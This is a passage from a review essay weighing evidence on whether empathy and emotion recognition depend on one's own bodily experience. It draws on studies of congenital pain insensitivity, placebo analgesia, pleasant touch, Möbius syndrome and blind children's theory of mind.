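People born without a limb offer a partial parallel, since they feel pain but never in the missing hand or foot. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, pictures of an injury to the body part they lack activated only brain regions associated with emotional empathy, such as the anterior insula. The researchers it cites concluded that people in such cases understand the pain by inference, without a matching bodily response. This conclusion is close to Danziger's account of his patients, although it relies on the same disputed region.

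### What one's own pain system adds

Experiments on people who feel pain provide evidence that empathy does draw on felt pain. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, temporarily reduced people's pain with a placebo, an inactive pill that participants believed to be a strong painkiller, and looked for a matching drop in empathy. In the scanner, each participant either received painful electric shocks or saw another person in the room apparently receive them. The researchers told participants that the other person's pain was unchanged.

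Of 102 participants, 49 received the placebo treatment and 53 did not. The average person in the placebo group rated her own pain lower than nearly 80% of the control group. She also rated the other person's pain lower than about 70% of the control group, and found it less unpleasant to watch. Activity in the anterior insula and mid-cingulate fell by a similar amount for the participant's own pain and the other person's, though in the right insula, taken alone, the drop for the other person's pain was not significant.

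Rütgen and colleagues acknowledged that activity in the same brain region need not mean the same mental process, so they ran a second experiment that did not depend on scans. Placebo pain relief works partly through the body's own opioids. Naltrexone blocks the receptors these opioids act on, so it should cancel the relief. If empathy for pain uses the same chemistry, naltrexone should also restore the empathy that the placebo had reduced. All 50 participants received the placebo treatment, and half also took naltrexone. The naltrexone group rated both their own pain and the other person's pain higher than the other participants did, and found the other person's pain more unpleasant to watch.

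The weakness of this design is that a placebo works through belief. Someone who thinks she has taken a strong painkiller may rate every shock as milder because she judges it by her own experience, or because she guesses what the experimenters expect. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to remove the effect of belief. Their volunteers took naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in another, at least a week apart. The researchers told them that both pills were contrast agents for the scanner, and the experimenters did not know which pill was which. Equipment failures reduced the sample to 35 people.

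Participants given naltrexone alone rated their own shocks as less painful and watching the other person's shocks as less unpleasant, although the drug should have increased pain because it blocks the body's natural relief. Their estimates of how much the other person was suffering did not change significantly. The table shows the change in ratings in each of the three experiments, in standard deviations. A minus sign means lower ratings. The last column compares the same people with themselves, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

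| Rating | Placebo against no treatment, Rütgen and colleagues | Placebo plus naltrexone against placebo alone, Rütgen and colleagues | Naltrexone against inactive pill, Braunstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain | −0.79 | +0.62 | −0.43 |
| The other person's pain | −0.52 | +0.70 | −0.21 (not significant) |
| Unpleasantness of watching | −0.44 | +0.63 | −0.36 |

Braunstein and colleagues take the last column as partial support for a shared mechanism, because felt pain and the unpleasantness of watching changed together, even though both moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted. That is a generous reading of a small effect. The result for unpleasantness only just reached significance and would not have done so after correction for the number of tests. The drug also made no measurable difference to how long people could keep a hand in cold water. Even so, when participants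 had no belief about painkillers, a change in felt pain went with a change in the discomfort of watching but not clearly with a change in judgement, so part of the 2015 effect on judgement may have come from belief.

Another limit is that the placebo experiments all come from one laboratory in Vienna, as Braunstein and colleagues point out, although a different group has reported similar effects of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, from the same Vienna laboratory, reports a clear failure to find the effect. A placebo gel applied only to the right hands of 45 people reduced pain in that hand, but they did not rate pictured injuries to right hands as any less painful than injuries to left hands. If empathy reproduced the bodily detail of pain, participants should have rated the right-hand injuries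 as less painful. Felt pain more likely contributes a general sense of how bad pain is than information about where it hurts.

*Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* compared people who report feeling pain when they see someone else hurt with people who do not. The first group also had a lower threshold for physical pain. This would be expected if people use their own pain to share another's, but also if some people are just more sensitive to everything.

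These experiments on people with normal pain do not contradict Danziger's results. They test whether people who can feel pain use that ability to judge pain in others, while his patients show how well people can manage without it. A right-handed woman with her right arm in plaster writes badly, but it doesn't follow that a woman born without a right hand cannot write. Danziger's patients have had their whole lives to learn another way of judging pain, whereas someone whose pain disappears for an hour has had no time to do so.

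### Pleasant touch

Pleasant touch offers a second test, because part of the innate reward of being stroked seems to depend on C-tactile fibres. These are thin, slow nerve fibres found in hairy skin, such as that of the forearm, but not in the palm. Löken (2009), in *A Pathway for Pleasant Touch*, recorded the activity of nerve fibres in people's skin while a soft brush stroked it at six speeds between 0.1 and 30 centimetres a second. The C-tactile fibres responded most at 1 to 10 centimetres a second, roughly the speed of a caress, and people rated those speeds as the most pleasant. The faster fibres that carry ordinary information about touch did not respond most at those speeds.

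Patients from one family in Sweden have fewer thin nerve fibres in their skin because of a mutation in the gene for nerve growth factor beta, which allowed researchers to study what happens when these fibres are scarce. Doctors classify the condition as type V hereditary sensory neuropathy. Patients with type V can feel contact, but this does not show whether they enjoy it.

In *Reduced C-afferent fibre density affects perceived pleasantness and empathy for touch*, Morrison, Löken and colleagues (2011) compared ten carriers with matched controls. The carriers found gentle, slow stroking of the arm less pleasant, and their ratings varied differently with stroking speed. The posterior insula, which receives signals from C-afferent fibres, responded differently to caress-like stroking than to other stroking in the controls but not in the carriers. When participants rated touch between other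 people, each person's ratings closely resembled their ratings of touch they felt themselves, so the carriers judged other people's caresses by their own unusual standard.

A person who doesn't much enjoy being stroked may wrongly assume that her friend feels the same, yet still care about her friend's pleasure. The study gives no evidence that the carriers cared less whether others were happy. Their ratings of felt and seen touch may also be similar partly because of rating habits, since a person who avoids the top of the scale for one will probably avoid it for the other.

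The patients who could not feel pain gave normal ratings to described injuries, while the touch patients' judgments of others reflected their own experience. Conversation and visible reactions might explain this difference. People often talk about what hurts and cry out when in pain, so somebody who feels no pain has many chances to correct mistaken ideas about it. People rarely mention that a stroke on the forearm feels best at three centimetres a second, and a pleasant touch often produces no visible reaction. But this explanation remains a guess, because the two studies used different tasks and the touch patients had lost only some of the relevant fibres.

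### Which claims about dependence hold up

Strict necessity and early necessity, two of the four ways a value could depend on a channel, both fail for knowing that others are in pain. Danziger's patients had been insensitive to pain since birth, but they did as well as people who feel pain at judging described pain and pained faces. Both claims also fail for affective empathy in general, on which the patients scored normally. Early necessity could still hold only if a little pain in infancy is enough. Danziger and colleagues describe their patients as "largely deprived" of ordinary pain, and some people with related conditions do feel headaches or the pain of childbirth.

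Whether people must be able to feel pain to share someone else's depends on what counts as sharing. If a patient who cannot feel pain sees a crushed finger and feels distress drawn from memories of grief, one could say that she feels something similar to the victim, because both states are awful, or that she feels sorry but not pained. The ratings and scans don't settle which description is right. The first implies that people can share pain without being able to feel it, while the second makes the ability to feel pain necessary almost by definition.

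The evidence best supports the view that feeling pain or touch contributes partly to empathy for it. Patients who do not feel pain gave lower and less consistent ratings of others' pain when they could judge only from the accident, and their emotional responses were weaker. Rütgen and colleagues' results in people with normal pain also support this view, as do the Swedish carriers' ratings for touch. Danziger's participants were adolescents and adults, so it is untested whether children who do not feel pain come to understand it later than other children.

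Redundancy also has some support, and it is compatible with partial contribution. Other people's faces, voices and words replaced the missing experience when they were available. This replacement works well when the injured person shows her pain or somebody describes it, but much less well when she keeps quiet. Redundancy predicts the closer link between empathy scores and pain ratings in the patients, since people who have lost one route should rely more on those that remain.

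### From ratings to helping

None of the studies of people born unable to feel pain observed what they do when someone is hurt. The nearest evidence comes from people who feel pain normally. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, let participants make a physical effort to reduce another person's pain. The 45 people who had taken a placebo painkiller put less effort into helping than the 45 controls, and they chose to help less often when the help they could give was smallest. The researchers attributed the difference in choices to how unpleasant participants found the other person's pain. But they did not find the expected difference in empathy between the groups, which makes this explanation less convincing.

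People with an unusually strong bodily response to others' pain appear to help more. Neuroscience News' *Mirror-Pain Synaesthetes* reports that people who feel others' pain in their own bodies were more generous in an experiment at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience in which helping required a personal sacrifice. The evidence on people who lost sensation in adulthood is confounded by chronic pain. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with complete spinal cord injuries scored lower than healthy people on questionnaires measuring perspective taking and empathic concern. But many people with these injuries have chronic pain, which also seemed to make them less inclined to respond helpfully, so the low scores can't be attributed to missing sensation alone.

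Danziger's patients, who had weaker emotional responses to the accident clips, might help others less if discomfort at others' pain is an important motive for helping. But if concern can motivate help without discomfort, as it seems to in an experienced nurse, they might help just as much once they know that someone is hurt. Their ratings don't show which is true. A search found no studies from 2023 to 2026 of empathy in people born unable to feel pain, and none from any year that followed their moral conduct. They would have difficulty with someone who is injured and says nothing, and if they failed to help, it could be because they didn't notice, didn't care, or both.

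## Emotion recognition and social life without facial movement

People who cannot feel pain judge other people's pain well when they can see their faces. But according to narrower versions of the simulation account, recognizing facial expressions depends on moving one's own face. People with Möbius syndrome provide the most direct test of that claim.

### The claim that we read faces by copying them

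Woloszyn, Hohol and Winkielman (2026) describe how one person understands another's smile. When a woman sees her friend smile, she automatically contracts the same cheek muscle he is using, usually too slightly for anyone to notice. On this account, an emotion is a pattern of linked behaviour, bodily state, brain activity and feeling, and activating one part sets off the others. Her faint smile therefore helps her quickly infer that he is pleased.

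*First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence* (Bate, Cook and colleagues, 2013) describes a variant of the theory that people read expressions by mimicking them. In this variant, the muscles need not move, and the brain only has to start preparing the commands that would produce a smile. Someone whose face has never moved gets no feedback from it, and her brain has presumably never learned those commands. On either version of the theory, she should struggle to read other people's faces.

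Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, defend the rival view that vision is enough to recognise an expression. On this view, people see thousands of faces, remember which arrangements of eyes and mouth go together, and know what each one means. Observers may still copy an expression, but this could be a friendly response to one they have already recognised.

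Experiments on people with mobile faces do not settle whether recognising emotion requires facial movement. *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception* (Japee, 2024) reviews studies in which biting on a pen, which stops the mouth from copying a smile, made people worse at recognising happy faces. But Vannuscorps and colleagues point out that something can influence perception without being necessary for it. Seeing a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears, yet people understand each other on the telephone. People who copy expressions more also do not seem to recognise them better. *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition* (Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only −0.06 between copying and recognition.

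### Early tests with photographs

Early studies of people with Möbius syndrome gave conflicting results. In 1984 Giannini and colleagues showed videotapes of people playing a slot machine to a woman with the syndrome, who had above-average intelligence. She had to tell from the players' faces which of three jackpots they were playing for. According to Bate and colleagues, 300 other people could do this, but she could not do it at all. In 2000 Calder and colleagues tested three people with the syndrome, and all three could name ordinary expressions. When the expressions were ambiguous, one did badly, one was borderline and one was normal.

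In 2010, Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto tested a much larger sample over the internet, asking 37 adults with Möbius syndrome and 37 controls to choose a label for the emotion in each of 42 photographs. The groups were about equally accurate, and people who reported being able to make more expressions did no better than those who reported fewer.

Even with two groups of 37, the study could easily have missed a deficit smaller than about two thirds of a standard deviation. Critics also objected that the early studies relied mostly on naming pictures without a time limit. Someone who needs an extra second to see that a colleague is annoyed would get full marks on such a test and still have trouble in a meeting.

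Bate and colleagues examined six people in more depth, comparing each with eight controls of similar age and IQ. The participants named the emotions in 60 clear expressions, then in 120 computer-made blends of easily confused emotions, such as surprise and disgust. Finally, they chose the best word for the state of mind shown in each of 36 photographs of eyes.

The researchers report that five of the six participants had some impairment in recognising emotion. They counted a low score on any single emotion as well as a low total, so any of fifteen scores could class a person as impaired. If those scores were unrelated, someone with no difficulty would have at least one low score about a third of the time. One man counted as impaired partly because he recognised nine happy faces out of ten, when every control had recognised all ten. Only three of the six had low total scores.

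Three of the participants show how loosely recognition followed movement. The figures in brackets are the averages of their controls.

| Participant | Facial movement | Clear expressions (of 60) | Blended expressions (of 120) | Eyes (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB3, woman, 39 | None | 39 (52) | 97 (110) | 20 (28) |
| MB4, woman, 49 | Slight puckering of the mouth | 51 (52) | 110 (110) | 26 (28) |
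| MB5, man, 27 | Can smile, purse his lips and move his forehead | 45 (51) | 88 (110) | 24 (29) |

The man who can smile did no better at recognizing emotions than the woman who can barely pucker her mouth, though he should have if recognition depended on copying expressions. She told the researchers that she had always been extremely interested in faces, and they noticed that she spent an unusually long time looking at theirs. This practice may have made up for any disadvantage she had.

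Four of the six also had trouble perceiving or remembering whose face they were looking at. Copying an expression should not help someone identify a face, so some of them probably had a wider problem with vision. Calder and colleagues had suggested that limited eye movement makes it harder for people with Möbius syndrome to look at faces in general.

Bate and colleagues also asked the participants to imagine an angry, frightened, happy or surprised face and answer questions about it, such as whether the lips curled up. Only one scored low, and he did as badly on questions about objects, such as where the date is on a penny. So most of them could picture expressions they had never made.

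### Two people who passed every test

Vannuscorps and colleagues reasoned that if people must copy a facial expression to recognise it quickly and accurately, then nobody born with a paralysed face should recognise expressions as well as other people do. A single exception would refute the claim. They tested eleven people with Möbius syndrome by video call and compared each with 25 highly educated young adults.

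Five of their eight experiments used facial expressions, in conditions where supporters of the simulation account had predicted that copying would matter. Participants saw a face for only 150 milliseconds, or for one second. They also watched video clips of expressions of varying strength, some faint, judged states of mind from the eyes alone, and told genuine smiles from forced ones. The other three experiments tested whether they could recognise individual faces and hear emotion in sentences in German, which none of them understood.

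To count as normal, a participant had to score no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the control average in all five expression experiments. The researchers first removed any control who had done unusually badly, which made the criterion stricter. Two of the eleven participants with facial paralysis met it. One of them was among the most severely paralysed people in the study and could only slightly move the corners of the mouth and the upper eyelids. When the two tried to imitate six expressions on video, the controls could not tell the expressions apart. Both participants mostly confused the same emotions as the controls did, which makes it less likely that they were using an unusual strategy.

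Nine failures in eleven is weaker evidence for the other side than it looks, because the standard for passing was very high. About 80% of ordinary people would pass any one experiment. If the five scores were unrelated, only about a third would pass all five, or three or four people in eleven. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, so the true number would be higher, and the two who passed are probably slightly fewer than expected. Seven of the nine who failed were at least as weak at recognising faces or emotional voices, which again suggests a broader difficulty.

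In the reviews published by the journal, Adrienne Wood, a psychologist whose own work supports a role for simulation, accepted that one normal performer counts against the strong claim, but she also wanted a comparison of the two groups. *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions* (Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues, 2022) later made that comparison using the published data. The Möbius group did worse in three of the five experiments, the two with briefly shown photographs and the one with eyes.

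Vannuscorps and colleagues had made their own comparison, adjusting for how well each person recognised faces and voices, and found no group difference in the four experiments they could analyse this way. But they had first dropped people with outlying low scores, which may have removed some people with a real deficit. Taken together, the two analyses most likely mean that people with Möbius syndrome read expressions somewhat less well on average, and that general problems with perception explain much of the gap.

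### Another route through the brain

Sessa and colleagues' main argument in 2022 was that researchers cannot tell from a normal score how a person achieved it. They recorded electrical brain activity from seven people with Möbius syndrome and seven controls. Each participant saw a face for three quarters of a second and then judged whether a second face had exactly the same expression. The faces came from graded series, such as one from pure sadness to pure anger in steps of 20%. For comparison, participants made the same judgement about animal shapes graded between a horse and a cow.

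The groups were similarly accurate, but controls answered faster for faces than for animals, while people with Möbius syndrome answered faster for animals. Their brains also began to respond differently to faces and animals several hundredths of a second later than the controls' did. In the controls, the estimated source of this response included premotor areas, which help to plan movements. In the Möbius group, it lay mainly towards the front of the temporal lobe, on a pathway that deals more with the shape and identity of a face. Sessa and colleagues call this degeneracy, a term from biology for different structures that do the same job. It is in effect redundancy inside the brain, whereas the other cases involved routes through the body.

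The study is small for such a conclusion. The researchers looked for face-sensitive activity in each group separately and did not directly test whether the two groups' pathways differed. The premotor activity in the controls could also follow recognition without contributing to it, as Vannuscorps and colleagues would expect.

Quettier, Maffei and colleagues (2023), in *Testing EEG functional connectivity between sensorimotor and face processing visual regions*, reanalysed the same recordings. Activity in the brain's movement areas and visual face areas was less closely synchronised in the people with Möbius syndrome than in the controls. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the data came from the same fourteen people, so the reanalysis adds little to the 2022 result.

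### Duller perception

Japee and her colleagues argued in 2023 that earlier tests were not sensitive enough to show a real loss. They measured how strong an expression had to be before people could detect it, rather than asking people to name full expressions. People with Möbius syndrome needed stronger expressions of happiness or fear than controls did, and they were also worse at perceiving movement in faces. But they did as well as controls at judging moving bodies, emotion in posture, and whether two pictures showed the same person.

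Poor eyesight or immobile eyes would probably have affected those other tasks too, so this pattern is better evidence for a specific effect of facial paralysis than anything in the earlier studies. It also fits poorly with the difficulty in recognizing facial identity that Bate and colleagues reported. Möbius syndrome varies a great deal, and small samples may differ in how many people also have visual problems.

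Sessa and colleagues' 2026 study is the only one to test people with facial paralysis from birth alongside people who acquired it later. It included 15 people with Möbius syndrome, 19 whose facial paralysis began later in life, and matched controls. Participants watched clear expressions posed by actors and ambiguous, spontaneous ones by non-actors. A separate sample of 117 adults had an average accuracy of 82% for the clear expressions and 55% for the ambiguous ones. A physiotherapist who did not know the patients' results graded how much each could move their face.

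| Correlation between facial movement and accuracy | Clear expressions | Ambiguous expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed from birth | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Paralysed later | 0.41 (not significant) | 0.60 |

Sessa and colleagues conclude that moving one's face early in life helps build an accurate visual memory of facial expressions. People who lose facial movement as adults keep that memory, so they are at a disadvantage only when an expression is hard to read. People paralysed from birth never build it properly and are somewhat unsure even about clear expressions.

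The gap between 0.62 and 0.41 means little by itself in groups of this size. When the researchers matched the groups for severity, the correlation for clear expressions was 0.57 in the Möbius group and almost zero in the other group. But the plausible range for the difference ran from 0.06, which is almost no difference, to more than 1.

Neither patient group was significantly less accurate than its controls on average, and in the Möbius group the averages were nearly the same. So if the most paralysed people scored below the controls, the least paralysed must have scored above them, and it is odd that mild paralysis should make people better at reading expressions. Sessa and colleagues reply that people rely mostly on vision in their tasks, and that patients did worse than controls on a set of extremely ambiguous faces from an earlier study. That could explain why the average gap was too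 small to see, but not why mild paralysis should be an advantage. The movement score may partly reflect something else, such as the extent of the underlying brainstem fault. The researchers checked several alternatives, including autistic traits, depression and skill with facial identity, and none explained the relation between movement and accuracy.

### What the two sides disagree about

Vannuscorps and colleagues asked whether anyone can recognise expressions quickly and accurately without being able to make them. Their two participants could, and Bate and colleagues' participant MB4 had already come close. This rules out both strict necessity and early necessity for this ability, unless the faint movements these people could make were enough. Their brains may have found another route to recognition, but both claims imply that no other route exists.

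Sessa and colleagues asked instead whether people with mobile faces ordinarily use their own movements to help read other people's faces. Studying people who never had those movements cannot answer that. One of the journal's reviewers remarked that humans can learn to tell thousands of bird species apart without imitating any of them, so it would be surprising if people could not read faces by sight alone when they had to. That would not show that everyone relies on sight alone.

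The remaining disagreement is over who has the burden of proof. Vannuscorps and colleagues told the reviewers that appealing to compensation protects the simulation account from unwelcome results until somebody shows what the compensation consists of. They also complained that the account's supporters treat poor performance by people with paralysed faces as evidence but discount good performance. This complaint is still partly justified, because Woloszyn and colleagues list Möbius syndrome among the main evidence for copying. But Japee's thresholds and Sessa and colleagues' correlations have given the partial-contribution claim better support since 2020.

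Studies of people born without arms or hands have found similar results. Vannuscorps and Caramazza found that they recognise other people's hand actions as quickly and accurately as anyone else. According to Sessa and colleagues' 2026 paper, they do worse when they see only a few moving points of light in place of the whole body. People with either condition manage well without being able to make the movement themselves when there is plenty to see, but may fall behind when there is little.

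This evidence covers only the part of cognitive empathy that relies on faces, so it does not show whether people with Möbius syndrome share others' feelings or care about them. One reason to expect them to do so less is the old idea that making an expression strengthens the feeling behind it. In a famous experiment, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. Japee reports that 17 research groups together failed to repeat the result, though a later meta-analysis found a small effect that varied between studies. If the effect is that small in people with mobile faces, a paralysed face probably doesn't flatten a person's emotions much.

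### What other people see

Blindness and insensitivity to pain change what a child perceives, while Möbius syndrome also makes it harder for other people to see what the child feels. For example, a girl with the syndrome might accidentally knock over a classmate's model and apologize. She may feel terrible, but her face doesn't show it, so the classmate may decide that she doesn't mean the apology.

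*Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* summarises research on reactions to facial palsy. Other people tend to see negative emotions in patients' faces even when the patients are smiling, and judge them less likeable and less trustworthy. This research covers facial palsy in general, including people whose faces are lopsided rather than still, so reactions to someone with Möbius syndrome may differ.

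Such misreadings could affect a child's moral development even if the child's capacity for concern is intact. Children learn a good deal about fairness and forgiveness by quarrelling with friends and making up. A girl whose classmates think she is cold may have fewer friends to practise with, and bullying may lead her to avoid other children altogether. *A Systematic Review of the Psychosocial Adjustment of Children and Adolescents* recommends that services routinely check children with Möbius syndrome for psychological difficulties, particularly social problems. It adds that parents may influence how well a child adjusts.

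In *Social anxiety in people with facial palsy*, Dring, Reeves and Hotton found that people with facial palsy more generally had more social anxiety than controls. Those who feared other people's judgement more, or did more to hide or correct their appearance, were more anxious about how they looked. The sample had too few men to say whether this holds for them. A survey like this also cannot show what came first. Anxious people may be more inclined to hide their faces, but years of being stared at would be enough to make many people anxious.

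Autism is another possible reason for social difficulty and trouble reading faces, but it is unlikely to explain most of the results on recognition. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* gives a range for autistic-like behaviour with a maximum of 5%, and even at that rate a group of 15 would contain fewer than one such person on average.

### Expression by voice and gesture

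Many people with facial paralysis say they have no difficulty socially. *Web-based sensitivity training for interacting with facial paralysis* suggests that this is partly because they express themselves in other ways, through gesture, posture, and the pitch and rhythm of their speech. For example, a girl with facial paralysis who breaks a classmate's model could put a hand on the classmate's arm, lower her voice and offer to help rebuild it. People whose faces are paralysed from birth develop these habits as they grow up, but someone who loses facial movement at fifty has to learn them as an adult.

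In *Training in Compensatory Strategies Enhances Rapport in Interactions*, Michael, Bogart and colleagues (2015) tested whether it helps to train teenagers with Möbius syndrome to use more gesture and other alternatives to facial expression. The five participants also discussed the problems they faced as a group and received advice on confidence, job interviews and relationships. According to the systematic review of children's adjustment, both the teenagers and the people they talked to became more expressive. Observers also rated their rapport, or how well they seemed to get on, more highly than before.

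This is a pilot study with five participants. The teenagers may simply have relaxed as they got used to meeting strangers, and an observer's rating of rapport does not show whether the partner wanted to see them again. Advice and practice were combined, so it is also impossible to say how much the gestures contributed.

If people become more expressive when a teenager with Möbius syndrome gestures more, they may well be less expressive than usual when she doesn't. A child with a still face might then grow up seeing fewer and fainter expressions than other children do. She would have had less practice at reading faces, and a smile might have to be stronger before she noticed it, as it did for the people in Japee's study, even if copying expressions plays no part in recognizing them. None of the studies of recognition measured how expressive the participants' families and friends had been.

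## Understanding other people without sight

Unlike a child with Möbius syndrome, a child born blind can move her face, but she cannot see other people's faces, where they are looking or what they are reaching for. She has to learn about other people's minds mostly from voices, touch and conversation.

### Smiling, attachment and shared attention

The child psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg made the best-known early observations in the 1960s and 1970s, when she followed a small group of American babies who were blind from birth. They smiled at their parents' voices in the first months of life, though less dependably than sighted babies smile at a face. Tickling and bouncing made them smile more reliably than voices did. Some parents took the lack of eye contact for a lack of interest, so Fraiberg taught them to watch the baby's hands, which often showed curiosity or affection when the face did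 not. The babies became attached to their parents, but their families had Fraiberg's help, so her observations can't show how they would have managed without it.

Domenici, Collignon and Lettieri (2025), in *Affect in the dark*, reviewed 82 studies of social understanding in blind people. They concluded that blind people's spontaneous expressions resemble those of sighted people, though blind children may use a smaller range. Sighted judges find it harder to recognise the expressions blind people make on request. Children therefore probably don't need to see a smile to produce one, but seeing other people's faces may help them learn to control their own expressions.

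Sharing attention to an object is harder for blind infants. By about ten months, sighted babies coordinate their gaze with an adult's, and later they also use pointing. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (Bedny and Saxe, 2012) gives the example of someone across the room who reaches for a teddy bear, grabs it and smiles. A sighted baby can see that this person wanted the bear and was pleased to get it, while a blind baby may not know that anything happened. Her father can put the bear in her hands and talk about it, but this works only for things that are within reach or make a noise.

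Bedny and Saxe report that blind babies are slow to reach for distant objects. When they begin to talk, they are less likely than sighted children of the same age to refer to other people's actions rather than their own. But their first words come at about the usual time, and by the age of three their vocabulary and grammar are largely indistinguishable from those of sighted children.

The psychologist Peter Hobson thought that shared attention was one of the foundations of theory of mind. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* summarises his view that a child learns about another person's attitude when both attend to the same thing and each is aware of the other's attention. For example, a girl who is afraid of a toy dog may see her father smile at it and learn that two people can feel differently about the same object. Blind children presumably have fewer such experiences.

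Blind parents cannot follow their sighted children's gaze, so these children provide a partial test of whether a child needs a parent who returns their gaze to learn to understand beliefs. Wysocka, Haman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of mind and executive functions in sighted children of blind parents*, found that such children did as well as the children of sighted parents on tasks about beliefs. A parent who returns the child's gaze is therefore probably not essential, although some of these children may have had a second parent who could see.

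### A false-belief task for blind children

Psychologists usually test theory of mind in young children by asking about someone who holds a false belief. In the standard task, which *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* describes, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Ann, moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, but young children often say the box, because they know the marble is there. Most children begin to pass between ages three and five.

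A blind child cannot watch the dolls, so researchers have designed versions that rely on touch or hearing. One of them uses a familiar song:

1. The experimenter plays a song that the child knows and stops it in the middle.
2. She asks the child what will come next when the music starts again.
3. The music starts again, but with the wrong phrase.
4. She asks about a friend who has not heard any of this. When the friend hears the beginning of the song, what will she expect to come next?

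The child passes if she says her friend will expect the usual continuation. She now knows that the recording is wrong, so she has to set aside her own knowledge and work out what someone without it would believe.

The choice of object can also make a test unfair to blind children. Domenici and colleagues discuss an earlier study that used a teapot filled with sand. A blind child may know that teapots hold tea only because someone told her so. When she finds sand, she might conclude that teapots sometimes hold sand and nobody had told her. She may then say that a friend would expect sand because she has misunderstood teapots, even if she understands that other people can have false beliefs.

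### How late blind children are

In early studies, blind children were four to seven years behind sighted children on false-belief tasks. Brambring and Asbrock (2010), in *Validity of False Belief Tasks in Blind Children*, suspected that the tests caused part of this delay. They gave tasks based on touch and hearing to 45 congenitally blind children aged four to ten and 37 sighted children aged three to six. The sighted children reached the pass mark at 61 months and the blind children at 80, a delay of 19 months. Brambring and Asbrock noted that blind children have similar delays in other areas of development.

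If better tests reduce a delay of at least four years to 19 months, most of the original delay probably came from the tests, but some of it seems to be real. Bedny and Saxe report that blind children were also delayed when the person they had to reason about was blind, so uncertainty about what sighted people can perceive doesn't fully explain the delay.

Blind children also take time to learn how sight works. Bedny and Saxe describe a blind six-year-old, Kelli, who knew that sighted people see with their eyes. But she thought they could see through their mouths with their eyes closed, as long as there was no food in the way.

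### Faults in the eye and faults in the brain

Begeer, Dik and colleagues (2014), in *A New Look at Theory of Mind in Children*, tried to separate the effects of blindness from those of the brain impairments that many blind children have. They gave theory-of-mind tasks designed for blind children to 22 children whose blindness had a neural cause, nine whose blindness was purely ocular, and 103 sighted children. The children with neural causes were delayed compared with the sighted children, but those with purely ocular blindness were not. Brambring and Asbrock, who had earlier attributed the delay to blindness itself, co-wrote the paper.

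Nine children are too few to show that ocular blindness causes no delay. By the standard calculation, comparing nine blind children with 103 sighted children gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or more. Testing a thousand sighted children would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the group of nine. Even if the two groups had the same average score, children with ocular blindness in general could plausibly be about 0.7 standard deviations behind.

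A significant delay in one blind group but not in the other also does not show that the two groups differ. A direct comparison of nine children with 22 could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The study is a good reason to distrust any delay found in a group with mixed causes of blindness, but it cannot rule out a delay of about a year caused by ocular blindness.

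Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, tested Chinese children aged seven to ten who were sighted, legally blind (with some remaining sight) or totally blind. They found a delay in theory of mind even after excluding children who were born prematurely or had brain injuries, brain tumours, encephalitis, autism or multiple disabilities. In one task, an opaque thermos cup turned out to contain sunflower seeds. The researchers chose the cup because blind children handle such cups at home and know what they are for.

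Yang and colleagues tested whether participants could work out what someone believes (a first-order task) and what one person thinks another person believes (a second-order task). The table shows the average scores.

| Group | Vocabulary | First-order tasks (of 4) | Second-order tasks (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted (60 children) | 51.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Legally blind (33) | 34.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
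| Totally blind (23) | 33.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The sighted children's vocabulary scores were about 50% higher than those of either blind group, although Bedny and Saxe describe blind children's language as nearly typical by age three. The blind children came from special schools and the sighted ones from a mainstream school and a preschool, so differences in schooling or family background may have affected both vocabulary and theory of mind.

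Yang and colleagues found that totally blind children with large vocabularies did about as well as sighted children, and concluded that language compensates for the lack of sight. But all the sighted children got full marks on the first-order tasks, so a larger vocabulary could not have raised their scores. Among the blind children, larger vocabularies went with better performance, but this is often true of sighted children too while they are still learning to pass.

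The comparison between the two blind groups is more informative, because the children were similar in age, vocabulary and type of school. The totally blind children did worse on first-order tasks, which suggests that even a little sight helps. The difference on second-order tasks was not quite significant. All the visually impaired children aged 11 and over got full marks on both kinds of task.

Yang and colleagues tested 166 visually impaired participants aged 7 to 19 with stories about faux pas, in which a character says something awkward without realising it. Age and vocabulary predicted who recognised a faux pas, but the amount of remaining sight did not once age and vocabulary were taken into account. The study had no sighted comparison group, but the result fits a delay that blind children make up as they grow older.

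Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023), in *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, studied children in the United States whose blindness was caused by problems in the eye or optic nerve. An experimenter read 20 stories to 12 blind and 21 sighted children aged four to eleven, and asked 51 questions about what the characters wanted, knew or believed, including some about blame. The blind children answered 70% correctly and the sighted children 80%. This difference was significant only when the researchers left out three sighted children whose ages fell outside the range of the blind group. The difference on the false-belief questions alone was not significant.

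Domenici and colleagues cite two other studies that found no delay. But Yang and colleagues point out that most of the children in those studies had some sight, and that only three of the 24 children in one study were totally blind.

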